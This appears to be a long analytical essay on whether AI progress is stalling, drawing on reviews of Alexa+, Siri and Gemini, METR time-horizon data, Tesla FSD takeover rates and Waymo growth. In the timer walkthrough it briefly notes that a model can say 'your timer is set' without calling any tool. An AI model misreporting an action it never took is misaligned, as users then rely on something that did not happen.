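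Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* is based on longer use by a reviewer who got access that October. He had started moving his home away from Alexa because the old version seemed to be getting buggier, but he changed his mind after using the new one. It turned on the exhaust fan when he said that the bathroom was damp, took several commands in one sentence, and added an event to his calendar for the first and third Tuesdays of every month. It almost always understood his five-year-old son, whose pauses and repeated words had regularly caused errors with the old Alexa.

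It also got both addresses wrong when he ordered an Uber, though it gave his home address correctly when he asked for it. For weeks it didn't recognise a motorised curtain in his kitchen, then one day it did. The old Siri had operated the curtain flawlessly. It recalled his mother's pie recipe perfectly from a photo, but two weeks later it needed extra prompting to find the recipe.

Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, from June 2026, reports similarly mixed results. Alexa+ easily produced a recipe for vegetarian moussaka, but read the dash before each ingredient aloud as "minus". Simple instructions took noticeably longer on older devices, usually a few seconds. Alexa+ also stated confidently that a 24-metre-deep Austrian lake was only a few metres deep, probably because it had confused the lake with a shallower one nearby. When the reviewer tried to reproduce the mistake in the Alexa app,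 the app gave the right answer every time.

The worst failure was a kitchen timer that disappeared. Alexa+ apparently mistook something the reviewer's parents said nearby for an instruction to delete it. The assistant now keeps listening for a few seconds after it replies, which lets people ask a follow-up question without repeating its name but can also disrupt long-standing functions such as timers.

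Read in order, the three reviews suggest that Alexa+ improved from a product nobody should want to one worth keeping. That may well be true, but three reviews from different people, in different homes with different devices, can't establish it. Roose might have been just as annoyed by the June 2026 version.

### Gemini in place of Google Assistant

Google has been replacing its older Assistant with Gemini, but there is less evidence about how well Gemini does everyday jobs than there is for Siri or Alexa. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, by a freelance journalist, describes often asking both assistants the same question, but it is mainly about how people access them.

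Every way of opening the assistant on an iPhone brought up the same Siri. On a Pixel phone, the search bar opened Google Search, which isn't quite Gemini, and speaking to Gemini took extra steps. Even after the writer set the power button to open Gemini, he kept getting a message to enable the microphone. While he was working on the article, Google emailed him that Gemini had replaced Assistant on all his compatible devices, which may remove some of those steps.

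The Gemini app has far more features than Siri and lets people choose between models, which Siri does not. The writer disliked Siri's lack of choice at first but came to prefer it. None of this shows whether Gemini sets a timer more reliably than Google Assistant did. Gemini for Home, the version for household devices, is the closer rival to Alexa+, but the Consumer Reports reviewer had only just received access to it when he finished his Alexa+ review.

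### What the usage figures count

Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, a figure Apple discussed with its November 2026 results, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). This total doesn't show how many people use Siri, since it could come from 250 million people making ten requests each or 1.25 billion making two. If somebody has to say "turn on the lights" three times, that may count as three requests, so a less reliable assistant could raise the total.

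Amazon's largest figure is for people who used its shopping assistant, not households that talk to Alexa+. Retail Dive (2026) reported that more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping, which helps people choose products, in the past 12 months. It replaced an earlier assistant called Rufus only in May, so the total presumably includes people who used Rufus. Asking one question during the year would be enough to be counted.

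In the second quarter of 2026, active users of Alexa for Shopping nearly doubled from a year earlier and interactions rose fivefold, so the average user interacted with it at least two and a half times as often. That suggests people find it useful, unless Amazon put it in front of them more often. Amazon also said that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. But Alexa+ is free with Prime, and Amazon planned to charge everyone else $20 a month, so the higher rates could reflect the price as much as the quality.

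Companies that make general chatbots usually count people, but over different periods. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google said that more than 650 million used the Gemini app every month. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in each monthly count but in only about a quarter of weekly counts. Both figures are over a year old, and neither can be compared with Siri's daily requests.

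### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

Apple's figure of 2.5 billion Siri requests a day helps in judging how much to read into a page of complaints. Even if Siri succeeded 99.9% of the time, it would fail 2.5 million times a day. An excellent assistant and a terrible one could therefore both fill Reddit with true complaints, and the threads would look much the same.

Good reviews can make an assistant seem more reliable than it is. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a report that Apple had delayed its new Siri features because they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. That was an earlier attempt, so the rate doesn't apply to the Siri AI of 2026. But if an assistant succeeded 80% of the time, and each result was independent of the others, a reviewer who tried five requests would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and might call it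 dependable.

A fixed list of questions is much better for tracking progress, because anyone can put the same questions to a later version and see whether the score has changed. In January 2025, Paul Kafasis asked Siri who had won each Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Siri got 20 of the 58 right, or 34%, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri failed super-easy Super Bowl test, getting 38 out of 58 wrong*. The test covers a narrow subject.

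The same episode showed how a review can catch a regression. The blogger John Gruber tried similar questions and found that Siri with Apple Intelligence, Apple's first set of AI features, did worse on one of them than the older Siri. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) explained that the older version had declined to answer and offered web links, the first of which was accurate but incomplete. One clear case is enough to prove that an upgrade made something worse for somebody. The slow watch timers are the same kind of evidence, and a benchmark that didn't test watches would not have found them.

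### Why people may see no progress

Many people haven't used the better versions of these assistants. Siri AI requires a newer device and a change in settings, so someone can install iOS 27 and still be using the old Siri. Alexa+ is slower on the older speakers that many homes still have. Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that heavy users of Siri AI will be able to buy more capacity. Someone who judges AI by the free assistant on their phone is therefore partly seeing the gap between what has been released and what people actually use.

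People also stop asking for things that once failed. Snell had trained himself so well not to use Siri that he struggled to remember it was now useful. Christoffel had long used it only for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car. TechRadar's writer had more or less given up on Siri once the novelty wore off, and Heer's biggest hurdle was remembering that it can "actually do things now". All four write about technology and had a professional reason to try again. The habit could last much longer among most owners, who have no such reason.

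People who learned years ago to ask an assistant only for simple tasks can even experience progress as decline. In an invented example, the old assistant sets timers correctly 99% of the time and handles open-ended requests 30% of the time, while the new one manages 95% and 85%. For someone who uses both equally, the success rate rises from about 65% to 90%. For someone who only sets timers, it falls from 99% to 95%, which means five times as many failures. Both users could accurately describe the same upgrade, one as an improvement and the other as a decline. The timer user has no reason to discover the improvement in open-ended requests and a good reason to switch back to the old assistant.

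Memory probably adds to this, because people are more likely to remember and retell the time a timer disappeared while dinner was in the oven than the many times timers went off as they should. Heer thinks people will have to overcome their distrust after 15 years in which Siri fell short of Apple's advertising. That is one writer's opinion, but it fits what the others say about their own habits.

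Surveys could show how common these attitudes are if they covered what people had tried recently and whether it worked better than before. The surveys that companies like to quote usually measure something else. In April 2026, a poll by Harris and the marketing company Quad found that 62% of Gen Z and millennials preferred to shop using AI tools, according to Retail Dive. That preference doesn't show whether they think an assistant such as Siri has improved since 2016.

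## Trend lines and how to tell whether one has flattened

Detecting a plateau takes a longer series of measurements than a comparison of this year's Siri with last year's. The yearly tests of Siri and Alexa ended in 2019, too early to provide one. Researchers have such a series for AI that writes software, and in 2025 they tried to put Tesla's driving software and agents that operate computers on the same scale.

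### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, tests how capable AI systems are. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by an AI with a given probability, usually 50%. At that level, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take the person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so its horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work.

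METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates.

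METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes. More capable AIs have a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. An AI with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

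Someone who needs an assistant to work nearly every time would care about a much shorter horizon. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 18 seconds for a model with a one-hour 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. But the calculation helps explain how METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, could report rapid progress while noting that AI agents couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

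### How fast the horizon has grown

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
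| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The growth rate depends on where the line starts. METR gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

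In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

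The drop from 17-fold to tenfold a year doesn't show that progress slowed. The 17-fold rate, a doubling every 89 days, was based on at most 11 models, and METR has since changed the tasks. An earlier change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler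 couldn't check.

### Computer use and driving on the same scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the idea to nine benchmarks, with a separate method for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). METR used published scores and ran almost no new tests. It estimated how long people needed for each task, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published scores. Where a benchmark reported only one overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6, as in its own tests.

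| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's FSD | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The study didn't cover speech, Siri or Alexa. Computer use is the closest match, because an assistant has to operate other software to move an appointment or order food. If the horizon for coding was 100 minutes, the horizon for computer use was 1 to 2.5 minutes.

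A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is about two years behind coding, which is also METR's estimate. An agent that failed to book a table in 2025 was therefore at roughly the stage that coding had reached in 2023, and computer use was improving about as fast as coding.

The cause may have been fairly narrow. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. An agent that chooses the right button but misses it scores no better than one that chooses the wrong button. METR doubted that inaccurate clicks explained everything, since agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

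METR found no kind of task on which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the data were patchy, which weakens this finding. Many benchmarks didn't record how long the tasks took people, and for one set of maths problems METR's Thomas Kwa built an app and timed himself. Some leaderboards also left out the best models. People may also build benchmarks mainly for skills that AI is about to learn, in which case a survey of benchmarks would miss areas where progress is slow.

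### Turning takeovers into a time horizon

METR had no timed driving tasks for Tesla, so it multiplied the average time between takeovers by ln 2, or 0.693, to estimate how long a drive has a 50% chance of needing no takeover. This follows from the formula used earlier for fatal crashes. If the average time between takeovers is m, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/m), which falls to 50% at t = m × ln 2.

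The volunteer tracker's figure for version 14 of Tesla's software was 1,950 miles between critical takeovers. At an assumed average of 30 mph, that is 65 hours, which converts to a time horizon of 45 hours. By this calculation, the software has a slightly longer horizon than GPT-6 Astra has for programming.

The comparison is meaningless because the driving figure measures reliability, while the software figure measures how difficult a single piece of work can be. METR points out in another context that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because each problem is separate. A long drive is much the same, since the fortieth hour is no harder than the first and only gives the car more chances to fail. METR also notes that the mean time between failures is already a valid measure for driving.

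The formula also assumes that takeovers are spread evenly, but a car may drive for weeks without trouble and then need three takeovers at the same badly marked junction.

These problems matter less for the growth rate. The factor of 0.693 applies to every version, so it cancels out when we compare them. A rate based on takeovers is still rough, though, because changes in drivers' habits and choice of roads don't cancel out.

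METR's rate of 0.6 doublings a year predates version 14, and the tracker's figures fit it well up to that point. The figure was 128 miles for version 10.12.2, from spring 2022, and 395 miles for version 13, which was in use by January 2025. That is 1.6 doublings in a little under three years, or about 0.6 a year.

Progress then sped up by either of two measures. From version 13 to version 14, the gain was 1.4 doublings between the builds with the most data, or 2.3 using the average for all of version 14, in at most a year and a half. But this is a single jump, and the tracker had already shown one flat stretch, between versions 11 and 12. A line through such uneven data gives only the average rate of progress, and nobody can tell from one large jump whether the next will be as large.

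### Why slow growth looks like a stall

A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months at one doubling every four months and about five and a half years at 0.6 doublings a year. Growth is exponential at both rates, and over a long enough period both would look dramatic on a chart.

The two rates of improvement feel very different to the person using the product. Suppose a Tesla owner drives the same distance every year and can expect to make ten critical takeovers in the first. At 0.6 doublings a year, the expected number would fall to 6.6 in the second. With counts this small, luck could easily hide the difference, and about one owner in four would count at least as many takeovers as before. At one doubling every four months, the expected number would fall to about one, which anybody would notice.

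The same arithmetic determines how long to wait before calling something a plateau. If a measurement could be off by a factor of two, as is typical of METR's recent horizons, a single measurement can't show that a system has stopped improving until the system is a factor of two behind its old trend. That takes one doubling time, which is about four months for programming and was 20 months for Tesla's software at its old rate.

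A year without measurable progress would therefore be surprising for coding models but not for FSD. Owners who complained that FSD had barely changed in the year before version 14 were right, but they had no good evidence that the long-term trend had ended, and version 14 soon showed that it hadn't.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Everything that grows exponentially in the real world eventually runs into some limit, so a sceptic can accept every point on METR's chart and still expect it to flatten. The usual picture is an S-curve, which rises ever more steeply at first and then levels off. Its simplest formula is:

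y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is much smaller than the other term, so y is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential.

An S-curve falls below the matching exponential by the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at half its ceiling it is 50% below. Suppose AI's time horizon has a hidden ceiling of 1,000 hours and now stands at 40 hours. It would be only 4% below the exponential, which nobody could detect when the measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. If the horizon started out doubling every four months, it would take another 18 months to reach 500 hours, where the gap would be a factor of two.

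METR replies that it fits an exponential because it has seen no evidence of slowing. It adds that an S-curve fitted only to its early part is nearly useless, because small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released up to March 2025. Both fitted much worse. This is a good defence of the exponential as a description of the past, but if early data can't show where a ceiling is, the chart can't rule one out.

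A better argument for a slowdown depends on identifying what will run out. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, points to the extra speed gained from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The essay puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

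Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budgets. If it takes 2% of the budget, a company can increase it tenfold and still use only 20%. Once it takes half, the company can at most double it without a bigger budget.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, whose setup hadn't been a focus of reinforcement learning, but Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

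The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet, and neither have the ones people announced in 2024 and 2025. METR's November update still gives a tenfold yearly increase. The forecast also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, so it could still be right.

To settle the question, METR would need tasks well beyond the models' current horizons and several new models, preferably from different companies. Suppose the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight. After eight months, the horizon would have doubled instead of quadrupling as the old trend predicted. That gap is only as large as the uncertainty in one measurement, so METR would need several models to confirm the change.

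Figures on how much computing power companies use for reinforcement learning would help to identify the cause. If growth has depended on raising the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning, it should slow first in programming and mathematics once that share stops rising. A general limit on AI would also slow growth in other kinds of work.

A combined trend can also speed up because the mix of its parts changes, even if no part grows faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of revenue at leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company having to grow faster.

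### How the scale can mislead

Most tests report a percentage, and percentages make progress look slow near 100%. A rise from 95% to 98% is three points, but it cuts errors from five in 100 to two, a fall of 60%. A rise from 50% to 53% is also three points but cuts errors by only 6%.

The logistic formula gives a similar result for task length. If all the tasks take people the same time and β is 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 53% corresponds to a horizon about 15% longer, while raising it from 95% to 98% corresponds to one three times as long. In the earlier example of ten commands a day, going from 95% to 98% would cut the share of days with a failure from 40% to 18%.

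A percentage score can't go above 100, so it has to flatten as it gets close, even if the system is improving as fast as ever. Plotting the error rate on a scale where every halving covers the same distance avoids this, because a fall from 4% to 2% then looks as large as a fall from 40% to 20%.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but their scale has problems too. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result means that some doublings were easier than others.

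*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further and argues that no measure of AI has units that stay the same size along the whole scale, as degrees Celsius do. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. On this view, "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" are equally hard to support.

This is mostly right about AI in general, but it is less of a problem for the narrower claims that concern users. Halving the number of takeovers per mile avoids the same number of takeovers whatever it implies about the software's ability. Claims that progress is slowing down or speeding up depend on the units, but to judge the strict claim that a system has stopped improving, we only need to rank its versions. If version 12 really does no better than version 11, changing the scale will not make it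 better.

### Telling a saturated test from a stalled system

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates systems. SWE-bench Verified was for a while the standard benchmark for AI programming. A model must repair a real fault reported in an open-source program, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

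Either fault can distort a trend. If the automatic tests wrongly reject every correct answer to 5% of the problems, a perfect programmer would score 95%, and scores will level off there no matter how good the models become. Training on the problems raises scores without a matching gain in skill.

In 2026, METR's chart reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model completes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures, which is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

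The original chart ended there and gained no new points for the next six months, even though companies kept releasing stronger models. There were too few hard tasks to measure those models, so the gap was not evidence that progress had slowed.

One way to tell whether progress has stalled or the test has reached its ceiling is to check whether anything else scores higher on the same test. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime models barely improved on τ-Voice's telecoms tasks while xAI's agents improved on the same tasks, so the plateau was in OpenAI's models. The flat stretch in Tesla's takeover figures was also a real plateau, because there is no maximum distance that a car can go without a takeover.

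If every system is stuck at the same score near the top, the test is more likely to be the cause than a stall in progress. It helps to check the questions that systems still fail, since some may be faulty. Another sign of a problem with the test is that longer tasks stop being harder for the systems. METR saw this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The time people needed for a question predicted how well older models did on it, but hardly predicted how well the best models did.

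A flat line in the middle of the scale, with other systems scoring higher, is much stronger evidence of a plateau, provided the developer was still working on the system.

### The November 2026 acceleration estimate

METR also has evidence that progress at one company has sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was helping Anthropic build better AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

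The main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

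Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate but concedes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

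The objection about units also applies here, because gaining twice as many index points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale. The published figures make some acceleration likely, but the estimate of a doubling depends partly on trusting METR's interpretation of data that nobody else can see.

It is also unclear how long the faster pace could last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reasons that progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' labour, so AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace at first. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the boost has to keep growing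 to hold the new pace. Cotra puts it at perhaps tenfold now.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers a twofold speed-up enough to rule out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold researchers back. A shortage that begins to matter later would be another way for the trend to bend, and the data so far can't rule it out.

### What the estimate leaves open for driving and speech

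"Well-specified" is an important limit because such tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer can usually check. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

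Everyday office work shows a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For 1 September 2026, the benchmark trend implied that the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times lower. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to a factor of 33. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

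One objection to Naam's comparison is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length had no solution, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no time horizon at 80% reliability. But this could explain the whole gap only if short tasks, as well as long ones, were impossible that often.

Driving has some of the features that made AI improve quickly at programming. A simulator can check automatically whether a car hit anything or crossed a line, and engineers can run the same junction thousands of times. Checking whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones is much harder. Waymo learned from cars on real roads that its fix for construction zones was incomplete. AI that writes code faster may shorten the time needed to produce the next fix, but not the time needed to drive the test miles. METR's estimate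 includes no driving data, so it can't show whether FSD or Waymo's software is improving at twice its old pace, or at 0.6 doublings a year.

Voice agents are probably closer to programming. A program can check the outcome of each call, as in τ-Voice, so a company can use reinforcement learning on the tasks. Better text models can also improve an agent such as GPT-Live-1, which sends its harder requests to them. But the outcome doesn't show whether the agent talked over the caller, and no simple check can determine whether "cancel that", said in a kitchen, was meant for the assistant or for somebody else in the room.

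## How long assistants and robotaxis took to reach the public, and why

A benchmark score shows what a system could do in a test on a particular date. People can use the system only once a company has turned it into a product, which can take years. Apple took 27 months to deliver the Siri it had promised, and most American cities still have no driverless taxis. A long wait may mean that the software wasn't good enough, or that the company lacked permits, cars or money.

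### Siri's rebuilding

In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that would draw on the owner's personal information and work across apps. It released Apple Intelligence that October without these features. In March 2025 it postponed them indefinitely and, according to AppleInsider, replaced the head of Siri, John Giannandrea, with Mike Rockwell. In October 2025 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said the new Siri would arrive in 2026.

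Apple had been trying to build the necessary models itself. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year deal to base its models on Google's Gemini. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes the reported terms, which neither company confirmed. Apple would pay about $1 billion a year and release the new Siri in two stages, with screen awareness and personal data in the spring and a full chatbot in iOS 27. Instead, the improvements promised in 2024 came with iOS 27, as Fortune (2026) reported when Apple presented Siri AI in June. Apple released Siri AI in September as a beta that owners have to switch on.

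After the June presentation, Rockwell gave Apple's explanation for the delay. According to Christoffel, he said Apple had a working version in 2025 that added tool use to the original Siri. But Apple felt this version didn't deliver the experience it wanted, so it chose a more ambitious design and, in Rockwell's words, "rebuilt Siri from the ground up".

According to the report that Willison quoted in March 2025, the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, so the delay may not have been just a matter of taste. The two accounts could both be true, because an engineer might call a version "working" when it fails one request in four and is still unfit for release. Nobody outside Apple has tested the abandoned version, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from poor reliability and how much from the decision to start again.

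According to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026), the finished product sends each request to a small model on the device, to Apple's private servers, or to a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The index of the owner's messages, photos and files stays on the device.

Even then, many people couldn't use Siri AI. Apple (2026) announced that it would start in English and only on recent devices. In the European Union, it would work on Macs but not at first on iPhones or iPads. Apple said it was looking for a way to offer Siri AI on those devices in the EU that preserved privacy and security. It held the product back from China while it dealt with regulatory requirements.

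### Alexa+ and its 70 models

Amazon had a harder start than Apple in one respect, because millions of households already relied on Alexa to run their lights and alarms. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, explained the problem to The New York Times in 2025 in the Kevin Roose review mentioned earlier, which The Star reprinted as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?*

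Because language models work with probabilities, Amazon had to rebuild many of the functions that programmers had written for the old Alexa. In an early internal demonstration, the new assistant took more than 30 seconds to play a song. Rausch said the models respond slowly when given a long set of instructions. They also tended to give overly long answers, and a request for a ten-minute timer might produce a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers.

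Amazon spent several years combining more than 70 models, some its own and some from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude. A router sends each request to the model that seems best suited to it, so that a small, fast model can handle easy requests and a larger one can handle harder ones, such as planning a trip to San Diego. But the router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has worked on it, and the estimate can be wrong.

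Testers had access to Alexa+ from March 2025. Amazon began offering it to anyone with an Echo speaker in December, according to *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025).

### Why a flexible model can be worse at timers

Suppose someone says "set a timer for ten minutes". A command-based assistant handles this in three steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
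2. The software matches the text to the timer intent and fills the slot with "ten minutes".
3. Fixed code starts a countdown of 600 seconds and plays a standard confirmation.

If the first two steps go right, the third almost always does. The same text also produces the same result every time.

An assistant with a language model and a router has more to do. In simplified form:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the software judges whether the speaker was talking to the assistant at all.
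2. The router chooses a model.
3. The model processes its instructions, a list of available tools, the recent conversation and the request.
4. It generates a tool call piece by piece, with each piece depending on probabilities. The call should be for a 600-second timer, but it could be for an alarm at ten o'clock. The model could also reply "your timer is set" without calling any tool.
5. The timer tool starts the countdown.
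6. The model receives the tool's result and generates a confirmation.

The third step adds delay, and steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 can each introduce an error. If each of those four steps independently works 99.5% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 98% of the time. The older assistant has only two such steps, so it would succeed about 99% of the time. The new assistant would fail about twice as often, even though each of its steps is just as reliable.

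One solution is to send simple requests straight to the old code, but the more natural the phrasing an assistant accepts, the harder it is to tell which requests are simple. To act on "ten more minutes", the software has to identify which timer the speaker means, and "the usual for the pasta" depends on an earlier conversation.

Longtime users had also learned to "speak Alexa", Rausch said, using phrases they knew would work. The old assistant's good record with timers is therefore partly due to users knowing how to ask. A fair test would include requests from people who haven't learned those phrases, and the new assistant might do better on them.

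Roose switched his speakers back to the old Alexa instead of waiting for the improvements that Rausch promised. But he blamed the difficulty of joining new models to old systems, and didn't conclude that language models could never make reliable assistants.

### Waymo from Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service grew slowly at first, then very fast, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, continues the record with the more detailed figures that Waymo has to report to California's Public Utilities Commission.

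| Period | Area | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | All cities | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | All cities | 250,000 |
| April to June 2026 | All cities | About 580,000 (estimate) |
| September 2025 | California | About 238,000 |
| April 2026 | California | 330,400 |
| July and August 2026 | California | About 288,000 |
| September 2026 | California | About 357,000 |

The estimate for all cities uses Waymo's safety data, which show 50.7 million driverless miles from April to June 2026. In California, Waymo gave about 15 rides for every 100 miles its cars drove in those months. If the ratio was the same elsewhere, the total was about 580,000 rides a week.

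On these figures, rides doubled about every five months between 2023 and 2025 and have since doubled about every 11 months, so growth has slowed but not stopped. Rides in California fell in the summer of 2026, when Waymo had suspended its freeway service, and then reached a record in September.

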